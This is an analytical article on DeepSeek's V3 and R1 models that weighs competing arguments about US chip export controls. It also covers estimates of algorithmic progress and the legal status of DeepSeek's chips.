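Open weights also support the argument, regardless of why DeepSeek became efficient. Once DeepSeek had released R1's parameters, companies anywhere could run the model on any chips that American rules didn't deny them. In Rhodium Group's price comparison, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Nebius, a cloud company outside China, offered R1 for $2.40, which Rhodium took as a sign that the low price came mainly from the model's design and not from a subsidy. DeepSeek had too few chips to serve the rush of new users in late January. American cloud providers and app developers then began to offer R1 themselves, so the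 shortage limited DeepSeek's own service much more than the model's spread.

Rhodium Group accepted only part of the wider argument. It thought DeepSeek had broken a barrier to the spread of open models. It questioned whether companies with closed models could earn back the cost of ever larger training runs, since a rival had matched o1 within four months. But it did not think better methods had weakened the case for large-scale computing, because developers outside China would use them to build more powerful models.

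Brookings concluded that the United States should outrun China through domestic investment and light regulation, and should adopt a "more rational" approach to chip controls, because broad controls cost American companies sales. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejected the stronger view, held by some, that the controls had backfired and must go. Others had doubts that went beyond DeepSeek. In *Questionable effectiveness of US export controls* (2025), Eichengreen considered faster Chinese development a more serious threat than China's retaliatory limits on rare earths. In Newsio's *In fighting AI chip trade war with China, there's one big mistake* (2025), John Villasenor called it "quixotic" to try to limit how fast people in 150 countries could multiply numbers.

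The view persisted after the initial shock. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, April 2026) repeated that Chinese laboratories were adapting to hardware limits, but accepted evidence that the controls reduce the computing power available to them.

Brookings lists Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft among its unrestricted donors and says that donations do not influence its findings. The large American cloud companies had a commercial reason to dislike the newest rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, because it limited where they could install chips. Rhodium Group reports that they broadly opposed it.

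### Nvidia's version of the argument

Nvidia had the most direct commercial interest in looser controls. It earned 17 percent of its revenue in China and had lobbied unsuccessfully against the AI Diffusion Framework, according to Fortune (2025). Before R1 came out, Nvidia had called the framework "misguided" and complained that it covered technology available in ordinary gaming computers. R1 gave the company a new argument for a position it already held.

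On the day its shares fell 17 percent, Nvidia praised DeepSeek, saying its work showed what developers could do with computing that fully complied with export rules (Nellis, 2025, *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*). The company added that inference requires large numbers of its chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attacked the controls more openly after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. In AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025), he said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. He added that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent since the start of the Biden administration. A week later, in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang argued that China would train and run advanced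 models with or without American chips, and that the open question was whether those models would run on American hardware. He said that keeping Nvidia out protected Chinese chipmakers from competition and would make them stronger abroad. Unlike Brookings, which had mainly described a boost to China's training methods, Huang was describing a boost to its chip industry.

Huang thought that compute mattered at least as much as before. On the same call, he said that the scaling laws remained intact and that reasoning models used hundreds to thousands of times as many tokens per task as earlier models. The two positions are compatible, and together they suited Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips everywhere, including in China. Nvidia had just taken a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter and thought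 the Chinese market would grow to nearly $50 billion. It also stood to gain from the spread of Chinese models. Nellis reported that Nvidia warned for the first time in its quarterly filing that restrictions on open models such as DeepSeek's could hurt its business.

### The case that nothing important changed

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote the best-known reply, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He accepted DeepSeek's cost figure but denied that it weakened the case for the controls.

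Amodei expects companies to respond to cheaper training by building better models, and then to raise their budgets too, because more intelligent systems are worth so much. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent. An improvement that halves the cost of each result, which he calls a twofold compute multiplier, lets a company reach 40 percent for $5 million. On the same scale, a company that still spends $10 million would reach about 46 percent. Amodei says laboratories regularly find small multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and very occasionally one of about 10.

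This is the performance effect with an added claim about what companies want. If the claim is right, V3 continued a familiar decline in costs. Amodei calculated that its cost was at best in line with the existing trend. He considered it new, and geopolitically important, that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings.

R1 impressed Amodei less than V3 did. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Several companies with strong base models could therefore produce good reasoning models cheaply. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies increased their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If he was right, DeepSeek would find the next generations of reasoning models much harder to match.

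Amodei's case for the controls also depends on a forecast. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have the chips. He feared that if China could get them too, it would direct more talent and money to military uses and might take a commanding lead. If China couldn't, the United States and its allies would have such systems to themselves for a while, and might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI.

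The controls can serve this purpose even if some chips get through. Amodei did not think they were designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. Smugglers could hide a billion dollars of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide ten or a hundred billion. He also rejected the claim that scarcity had produced V3. He thought DeepSeek's resources were not much smaller than those of its American rivals, and he credited its success to very talented engineers.

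In *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, compared compute with fuel. It argued that if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. The comparison holds only if people respond to cheaper driving by driving much more. The foundation expected demand for compute to grow similarly, because training reasoning models and agents requires enormous quantities of machine-generated data.

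Unlike Amodei, the foundation granted that the controls had made DeepSeek look for ways to get more from its hardware. But it pointed out that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90 percent of their chips. Researchers with plenty of hardware work on different problems, and one result was the reasoning method that OpenAI introduced with o1.

The foundation saw one excellent model as a single data point, and thought the controls served to limit China's total computing power. It argued that they had yet to take full effect and that this was the worst time to drop them, because China had just announced a plan to spend a trillion yuan (about $139 billion) on AI data centres. It wanted Washington to restrict the H20, stop Chinese companies from renting controlled chips through foreign cloud services, and give the Bureau of Industry and Security better tools. But it expected models as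 good as the best of 2024 to spread "by default", and thought licensing would probably fail to control their release.

Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with DeepSeek's. Rhodium Group notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had lost billions of dollars developing such models and that cheap open rivals threatened their prices. Both companies lobbied for tighter controls in the name of national security, and Rhodium saw a business interest in holding back foreign competitors. But Amodei had called for stronger controls before R1 appeared, and he wrote that he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. The foundation had no chips or models to sell and argued openly for American dominance in AI.

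### The case that controls buy time

In late January 2025, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang published an essay on what DeepSeek meant for the controls. Heim had co-written the Sastry and Pilz papers, and Huang had written about Beijing's plans for global AI governance. They agreed with Amodei that V3's cost was in line with earlier efficiency gains and that the controls should stay, but they expected less from the controls than he did.

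Heim and Huang start from the access effect, which hardware controls cannot hold back forever. Controls can still limit how widely a country uses AI. One training run needs few chips compared with a whole industry, so controls can easily miss it. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their compute to run models for users, and did so even before reasoning models. Companies also use those chips to generate training data for their next models, so a shortage slows later development as well.

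The controls' effect on national security therefore depends on how a model is used. Mass surveillance requires a model to process huge amounts of material, so a lack of chips could seriously hinder it. The controls matter less when only one user needs the model. Heim and Huang therefore wanted governments to use the time that controls provide to build institutions that identify and assess AI risks, and to develop defences against harmful uses by adversaries.

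This standard of success differs from Amodei's. He wanted the controls to keep China from getting millions of chips at a decisive moment, which he placed in 2026 or 2027. For Heim and Huang, a delay would be useful even if China later reached the same capabilities, as long as democracies had prepared for it.

Heim and Huang also reversed the scarcity argument. Researchers find efficient methods by trial and error, so learning to use fewer chips may require many at the start, and DeepSeek had access to a large number. They quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who estimated that Chinese developers needed twice the computing power for the same results, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, or four times in total. He said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but the embargo on advanced chips. His fourfold figure measures how much more computing Chinese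 methods required, not how many chips China lacked. If he was right, Chinese developers were still less efficient than their rivals when he spoke, despite the shortage.

Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, also thought the controls were worth keeping, although they could not stop a company from building a particular model. One reason they could not was distillation, in which a developer spends much less money by training a model on a stronger model's answers. He thought DeepSeek had probably done this with OpenAI's output, because V3 often identified itself as an OpenAI model. But the controls could deny China the computing power to serve AI to millions or billions of people, and Ball expected the economic and military benefits to come from AI use at that scale. He compared compute to energy because having more of it almost never hurts.

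Ball wanted different preparations from Heim and Huang. He did not think R1 was capable enough for truly dangerous uses, such as large autonomous cyberattacks, and he thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks until models reached that point. Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models openly, which worried him. A bill that would have let the Commerce Department ban such releases had nearly been included in the annual defence act. He also feared that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American developers, as analysts expected as many as a thousand AI bills in 2025.

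The three researchers had positions to defend, even though they weren't selling chips or models. Heim's published work would have been much less persuasive if compute had stopped mattering. Ball used the episode to argue against state regulation of AI, a dispute that had little to do with chips.

### What each reading predicts

The three positions imply different predictions about events after January 2025. Their proponents did not make a forecast on every question, so some entries below are inferred from their premises. For example, Brookings and Amodei did not discuss compute thresholds. Nvidia would accept much of the first column but expected demand for chips to rise steeply.

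| Question | The compute assumptions failed | Nothing important changed | Capabilities spread and controls buy time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost trend | Scarcity produces savings beyond the usual trend, with Chinese developers in the lead | Costs keep falling at about the usual rate, and American companies soon make similar savings | Costs keep falling, which brings each capability within reach of more developers |
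| Computing behind the run | DeepSeek had far less than its American rivals | DeepSeek's total resources were not vastly smaller than theirs | DeepSeek needed access to many chips to discover how to use fewer |
| Chip demand | Developers can compete without ever larger purchases | Demand rises as companies put savings into stronger models | Demand rises, especially for running models and generating data |
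| DeepSeek's later progress | It stays close to the best American models despite the controls | It falls behind as spending on reasoning models grows | It keeps producing good models but struggles to expand and to serve many users |
| Compute thresholds | They miss more and more powerful models | They still cover the newest and largest models, but cannot contain those of 2024's standard | They identify the first developers to reach a new capability, for a limited time |

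## Whether the low cost was ordinary algorithmic progress

V3 was surprisingly cheap only if it cost less than expected from the existing decline in training costs. Amodei thought V3 was on trend at best, and he showed most of his arithmetic, so others can change the numbers and check whether his conclusion still holds.

### Amodei's calculation

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year. A paper his team published in 2020 had estimated that better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of 1.68 a year. He thought progress had probably sped up a good deal since then, and that figure also left out better hardware and more efficient use of it.

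Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote. At his rate, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 worse than Sonnet and GPT-4o by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, which means that a developer with the same methods could have reached V3's level for half the money. Multiplying the two factors gives the saving to expect:

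saving = r^t × q

Here r is the factor by which cost falls each year, t is the number of years between the models, and q is a factor that allows for V3's lower quality. With r = 4, t = 1 and q = 2, the saving is eightfold, so Amodei considered it normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier.

V3's reported cost of $5.6 million is an eighth of about $45 million, so V3 was exactly on this trend if Sonnet cost that much. Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", and Anthropic has never published a more exact figure, so outsiders can't tell whether V3 was on trend. They can, however, calculate what Sonnet must have cost for V3 to be on trend at various rates.

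| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving after 9 to 12 months, including the factor of two | American cost that would put V3 on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | 3.0 to 3.4 | $16–19 million |
| 3-fold | 4.6 to 6.0 | $25–33 million |
| 4-fold | 5.7 to 8.0 | $32–45 million |
| 10-fold | 11 to 20 | $63–112 million |

If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, then for any Sonnet cost in that range, V3 was ahead of a trend of 1.68-fold a year and behind a trend of tenfold a year. With a trend of three- or fourfold a year, the result depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

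The other two inputs are also open to argument. Amodei dated V3's training to November and December 2024, so the two training runs were more like seven to ten months apart, an interval he used elsewhere in the essay. That lowers the expected saving at his rate to a factor of between 4.5 and 6.3. The twofold allowance for quality matters more, because it equals six months of progress at fourfold a year. Amodei called it generous to DeepSeek and pointed to Sonnet's lead in practical programming, but V3 was much better than Sonnet at competition mathematics. Without the allowance, V3 would be ahead of his trend if Sonnet had cost more than about $22 million.

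### Why Llama gives a different answer

Willison and Josephson (2025), the latter in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, both make a comparison that needs no private figures, between V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama took eleven times as many GPU hours to train. Counting operations gives the same ratio. At six operations per parameter per token, training Llama's 405 billion parameters on about as much text as V3 took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, against 3.3 × 10^24 for V3.

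Because the two ratios agree, an hour of chip time must have done about the same amount of useful work in both runs. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling only brought its H800s roughly level with Meta's H100s, so the saving came from needing fewer operations.

Meta released its Llama model in July 2024, five months before V3. If costs fall fourfold a year, a model released five months later should be 1.8 times cheaper. Even if the two models were only equally good, V3's cost was a sixth of what that rate would predict. Costs would have to fall about 300-fold a year to explain the gap between Llama and V3.

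So V3's cost looks roughly ordinary beside Claude's and extraordinary beside Llama's. Much of the difference comes from Meta's choice of a dense design when mixture of experts was available. Mercer and colleagues trace the use of mixture of experts in language models to Google's GShard in 2020 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral in January 2024, the month DeepSeek published its own version. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says Llama 3.1 405B is widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. At $2 per GPU hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million, more than any natural reading of Amodei's hint about Sonnet would suggest for that model. The comparison with Llama therefore reflects how far Meta was behind the best practice of 2024 as well as how far DeepSeek had moved beyond it.

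Despite the elevenfold gap, Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, concluded that V3 is consistent with the known scaling laws, though at an especially favourable place in them. He put V3's dimensions into general formulas for the operations that a transformer needs. (The transformer is the design behind V3, Llama and nearly all other current language models.) He got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. His cost estimate of $2.9 million is about half of DeepSeek's because he assumed that a chip costs $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour.

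The close match is partly luck. Press counts a multiplication and the addition that goes with it as one operation instead of the usual two, which lowers his total. He also assumes that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages of 32,000 tokens, which raises the total, because DeepSeek used about 4,000 for nearly all of pre-training. The result is still about the right size, but it shows only that a model with V3's dimensions should cost about what DeepSeek said. Press notes that his formulas don't directly bear on performance, and people had been surprised by how well V3 performed for its cost.

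### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much capability should have grown from the extra compute alone and credit the rest to better methods. They usually express the result as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The estimate also includes gains from better training data, even though data is not an algorithm.

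The 1.68-fold rate that Amodei quoted probably comes from a 2020 paper on image recognition, not language models. In that paper, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. That is about 1.7-fold a year, close to Amodei's figure.

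For language models, the usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. Using updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 for the yearly rate. The method assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. One of the paper's authors, writing for Epoch AI, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

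Another difficulty is that tests wear out. Models soon score close to 100 percent on an old test, and early models score zero on a new one, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 tests into one scale by using models that had taken several of them. They gave each of 179 models a capability score C and related it to training compute F:

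C = k × log F + b

The number k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that one developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, and all three were Meta's: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

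e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Small errors in k have large effects because k divides the exponent. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fall of about fourfold a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20-fold. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50-fold. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. Tracking the best methods is arguably fairer for V3, which stood out for its efficiency.

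### Catching up is cheaper than leading

These estimates mix progress at the frontier with the falling cost of catching up, although the two matter separately for policy. A follower knows the goal is attainable, can often read how others reached it, and may save compute through distillation. DeepSeek was catching up with both V3 and R1, since OpenAI and Anthropic had reached similar performance months earlier.

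In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. He used models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, and their scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each level on the index, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. He then fitted a line through those models to calculate the yearly fall in compute. The median across levels was 16-fold. An average with weights Scher chose by judgement was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

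The results varied widely between levels. The compute needed to score 50 fell only twofold a year, based on two models, while the compute needed to score 45 fell 30,000-fold a year. Shah, who had also co-written the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that this spread showed the method was unreliable. He also thought the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, because a later model can easily match one that wasted compute while using less. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew his second objection.

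Shah's other objections still stand. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular tests, and test answers may leak into training data. Reasoning models also shift some compute from training to use, so training compute no longer measures all the compute needed for a given result. But he agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up. By the end of the exchange, he was forecasting a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, and Scher expected about 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the figure would lie between 2 and 200.

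At 16-fold a year, a model of Sonnet's quality should have become 8 to 16 times cheaper to train after nine to twelve months, before allowing for V3's shortcomings. On most readings of Amodei's hint, V3 was not that much cheaper. This supports Amodei less than it appears to, because DeepSeek's own models helped set the 16-fold rate. Scher also left out leading closed models such as o1, because no good compute estimates exist for them.

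*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that company-specific advantages let DeepSeek use compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers. Microsoft's figure was 60.5, perhaps because its small Phi models were trained on synthetic text, and the compute used to generate that text isn't counted as training compute. DeepSeek's advantage looks modest by comparison, which fits the view that it mostly made good use of methods available to everyone. However, the estimate compares DeepSeek only with small developers, so it does not show how DeepSeek compared with OpenAI or Anthropic.

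Small developers depend on those shared methods to catch up with large ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models this process, assumes that improvements reach everyone but acknowledges that leaders can keep some of theirs secret. Secrecy would slow the small developers considerably, but they would still catch up in the long run if some progress continued to be shared. DeepSeek added to the shared methods by publishing how it had built V3.

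### Gains that grow with scale

All of these rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by trying to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested improvements, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold at that size, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

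They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times more efficient than the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one, which took more compute. Extending the trend to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between parameters and training text, which also matters more at large scale, multiplies the gain by 3.7. With smaller improvements included, the total gain comes to about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. For someone using only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been as little as 20-fold.

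The study's conclusions apply to a scale about five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments, by Epoch AI's count. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while V3 uses 37 billion for each token. The study also stops at 2023 and does not test the effect of better data.

If the finding holds, there is no single trend in algorithmic progress to compare V3 with. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers that use a mixture of experts. The measured efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year when the baseline is LSTMs, but not at all when it is dense transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

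If a mixture of experts saves a factor of two, the same figure from earlier research, then other causes must explain more than a factor of five of V3's elevenfold advantage over Llama. Epoch AI suspects that data account for a large part of efficiency gains in general. At tenfold a year, V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than those of OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Between the two releases, developers replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text and with synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. The large share of mathematics and code in V3's training data fits this explanation, but DeepSeek did not publish the data, so outsiders can't measure their contribution.

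Josephson disagrees about the mixture of experts. He says V3's most important innovations work best at large scale. If so, a fixed factor of two would understate their value to DeepSeek. He bases this view on his reading of the literature, since his team's experiments used a model with 165 million parameters and did not include a mixture of experts.

Either way, V3 is poor evidence of what a developer with little compute can do. DeepSeek used about 250 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical for notable models in 2023, enough to benefit from methods that work better at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), however, raises the possibility that developers found such methods because they were increasing their compute and looking for whatever worked at larger scales. If so, a laboratory short of chips might instead find methods that work better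 at small scale, which would give the scarcity argument some support. No one has yet shown that this happened at DeepSeek.

The estimates now range from 2-fold to 60-fold a year.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
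| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the average | 2 to 200 around Scher's own forecast of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Identified inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Depends on scale and on the baseline |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

These rates measure compute, while Amodei's measures money and so includes cheaper hardware. If we ignore that difference, we can use Epoch AI's range of 2- to 50-fold a year in his formula. V3 would then be on trend if the American model had cost anything from $19 million to more than $500 million. Almost any reading of "a few tens of millions" falls inside that range. This does little to confirm Amodei's view, because almost any cost would have fit. But it does mean that V3's cost cannot show a break with earlier progress,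 which the case against compute-based policy needed it to show. The saving relative to Llama is too large for the range, since even 50-fold a year would allow only about a fivefold saving in five months. The most likely reason is that Llama was inefficient.

### R1 and the start of a new curve

None of these rates properly covers R1, because reinforcement learning accounted for most of its advantage over V3. Epoch AI says there is too little public information about the compute used after pre-training to work out a trend. It does cite Ho and Berg's estimate that, on tests such as GPQA, the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pre-training compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model using about 5 percent more GPU hours, although users then paid for the longer answers.

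Amodei's "crossover point" rests on arithmetic. If each tenfold increase in spending brings a similar gain, going from $100,000 to $1 million takes another $900,000, while going from $100 million to $1 billion takes another $900 million. In January 2025 Amodei could only say that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". Eight months later, DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 confirmed this, at least for the final runs.

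Other developers also found it cheap to start building reasoning models. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Mercer and colleagues report that it scored 77.5 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8. Five days earlier, the Chinese company iFlytek had launched a reasoning model that it said it had trained entirely on domestic computing systems. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology then applied reinforcement learning to a model with only 7 billion parameters that was already specialised in mathematics. Using 8,000 mathematics problems, they raised its AIME score from 16.7 to 33.3 percent. They used the older proximal policy optimization rather than DeepSeek's algorithm, so the gain did not depend on DeepSeek's method.

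Amodei rated R1 below V3 but did not mention R1-Zero. That model succeeded without human examples of reasoning, which was a substantial finding to publish, however little the computing cost.

### Whether cheap entry came to an end

Amodei expected the period of low costs to end quickly as companies spent much more on reinforcement learning, and some of that spending has begun. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions on data, including the environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Little is known about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning.

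Entry nevertheless stayed cheap for longer than Amodei's wording suggested. In the results table of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the series for scores of 35 and 40 both begin on 20 January 2025, so R1 is presumably the first model in each. Over the next eight months, the compute needed to reach those scores fell at yearly rates of 26-fold and 16-fold, respectively. Other developers were catching up with R1 about as fast as DeepSeek had caught up with American developers.

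DeepSeek's own progress is harder to reconcile with the forecast. In September 2025 it released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the same index, at least 20 points above R1 if R1 began those series. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, only about 15 percent more than V3's pre-training. That estimate may miss much of the reinforcement learning. But even if DeepSeek had spent ten times as many GPU hours on reinforcement learning as it had on R1, that would have been only about half as many as it used for V3, and would have cost about $3 million at $2 per GPU hour.

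Amodei could still have been right about the best models. The leading American developers have not published how much compute they used for their reasoning models, so these figures cannot show what it cost to match them in late 2025. The figures do show that developers could still build good reasoning models for far less than the sums he had in mind.

He may also have been wrong about the main barrier to staying at the frontier. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause. If so, staying at the frontier became more expensive partly because of the work of preparing tasks and training examples, which chip restrictions affect only indirectly.

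## How much computing stood behind the final run

V3's final training run used 2,048 chips for about two months. Interpretations of the events of January 2025 differ over how many other chips DeepSeek had. If it owned little more than that cluster, it had developed its methods on a small budget, and chip controls could do little to constrain a laboratory that needed so few chips. If it owned tens of thousands of chips, it was a well-equipped laboratory, and V3's success is much less surprising.

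### DeepSeek's chips in early 2025

The oldest chips are the best documented. DeepSeek's parent fund, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s in 2021, and the group's engineers described the cluster in a technical paper in August 2024. DeepSeek later said it first tried R1's methods on A100s, which fits with this. The figure of 2,048 H800s comes from DeepSeek's own V3 report, and the hours it gives for them are plausible for a model of that size. R1's training used 512 H800s, which may have been some of the same chips.

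Higher figures come from one source, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They thought about 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so were presumably H20s, and they added that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them at several sites, and used them for trading as well as AI. Patel and colleagues introduced these numbers with "we believe" and referred readers to SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market for details, so most people have to take the estimate on trust.

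Other people repeated the 50,000 figure, which made it look better supported than it was. Their accounts probably all go back to SemiAnalysis, so their agreement adds no evidence. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Stratechery guessed that he was relying on a November 2024 post by Patel, which had said "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Amodei also spoke of 50,000 H100s in interviews, then corrected himself in a footnote to his essay, saying that the reports described a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China listed 60,000 chips, adding the A100s to SemiAnalysis's 50,000.

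Amodei's correction changes the comparison of training power a good deal, although he wrote that it didn't change the situation much. Nvidia rates the H20 at about 15 percent of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so 30,000 H20s have the power of about 4,500 H100s, and DeepSeek's whole Hopper stock has the power of about 24,500. Amodei had guessed that DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. If those companies mostly used H100s, the gap in training power was between fourfold and sixfold. The gap would have been smaller for inference, because the H20 has more memory than the H100 and can read it faster.

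Patel and colleagues estimated the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They were more confident that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips. Amodei guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips cost about $1 billion. The House committee reported that High-Flyer initially provided $420 million, which is closest to the $500 million estimate, though later investment may have added to that funding.

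None of these sums is the cost of V3, since the same chips were used for many projects over several years. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* found no substantive evidence against DeepSeek's cost claim, but noted that the company itself chose how to report the cost.

### Which of the chips were legal

The legal status of each chip depends on when DeepSeek acquired it, because Washington tightened the rules twice after 2022.

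| Chips | Number | Source | Status at the likely time of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | The group's own technical paper | Bought before any ban |
| H800 used for V3 | 2,048 | DeepSeek's V3 report | Permitted until October 2023 |
| H800 in total | About 10,000 | SemiAnalysis estimate | Permitted until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 30,000 | Remainder of the SemiAnalysis estimate | Permitted until April 2025 |
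| H100 | About 10,000 | SemiAnalysis estimate | Barred from China throughout |

The Washington policy institute IFP calculated that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the ban, long enough for a well-funded company to buy thousands. DeepSeek has not published its purchase records, and Amodei said only that its H800s had "probably" shipped before the ban.

Only the H100s suggest smuggling. Amodei reasoned that DeepSeek must have smuggled any it had, because the United States had barred them from China since their release. His reasoning assumes the chips were in China. SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to them, and in early 2025 a Chinese company could still rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre without breaking the export rules. But SemiAnalysis also reported that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, which makes renting less likely.

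If the estimates are right, about a sixth of the 60,000 chips were illegal to export to China when DeepSeek got them. The House committee made the situation sound more alarming by saying that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of "currently restricted" chips, a description that also covers A100s and H800s that High-Flyer and DeepSeek could have bought legally.

Nvidia replied, in a statement Amodei quotes, that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". That could be true of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek says it trained on H800s, even if the company also used smuggled H100s for other work. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, since evidence of smuggling would have strengthened the case for tighter controls on its sales.

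The press reported in late January 2025 that the US Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. A month later Singapore charged three people with fraud, after police had reportedly raided 22 sites and arrested nine. The House committee nevertheless described this as a case about illegal exports to DeepSeek. The link to Nvidia's chips came from press reports, and a Singaporean minister said only that the servers involved might contain them.

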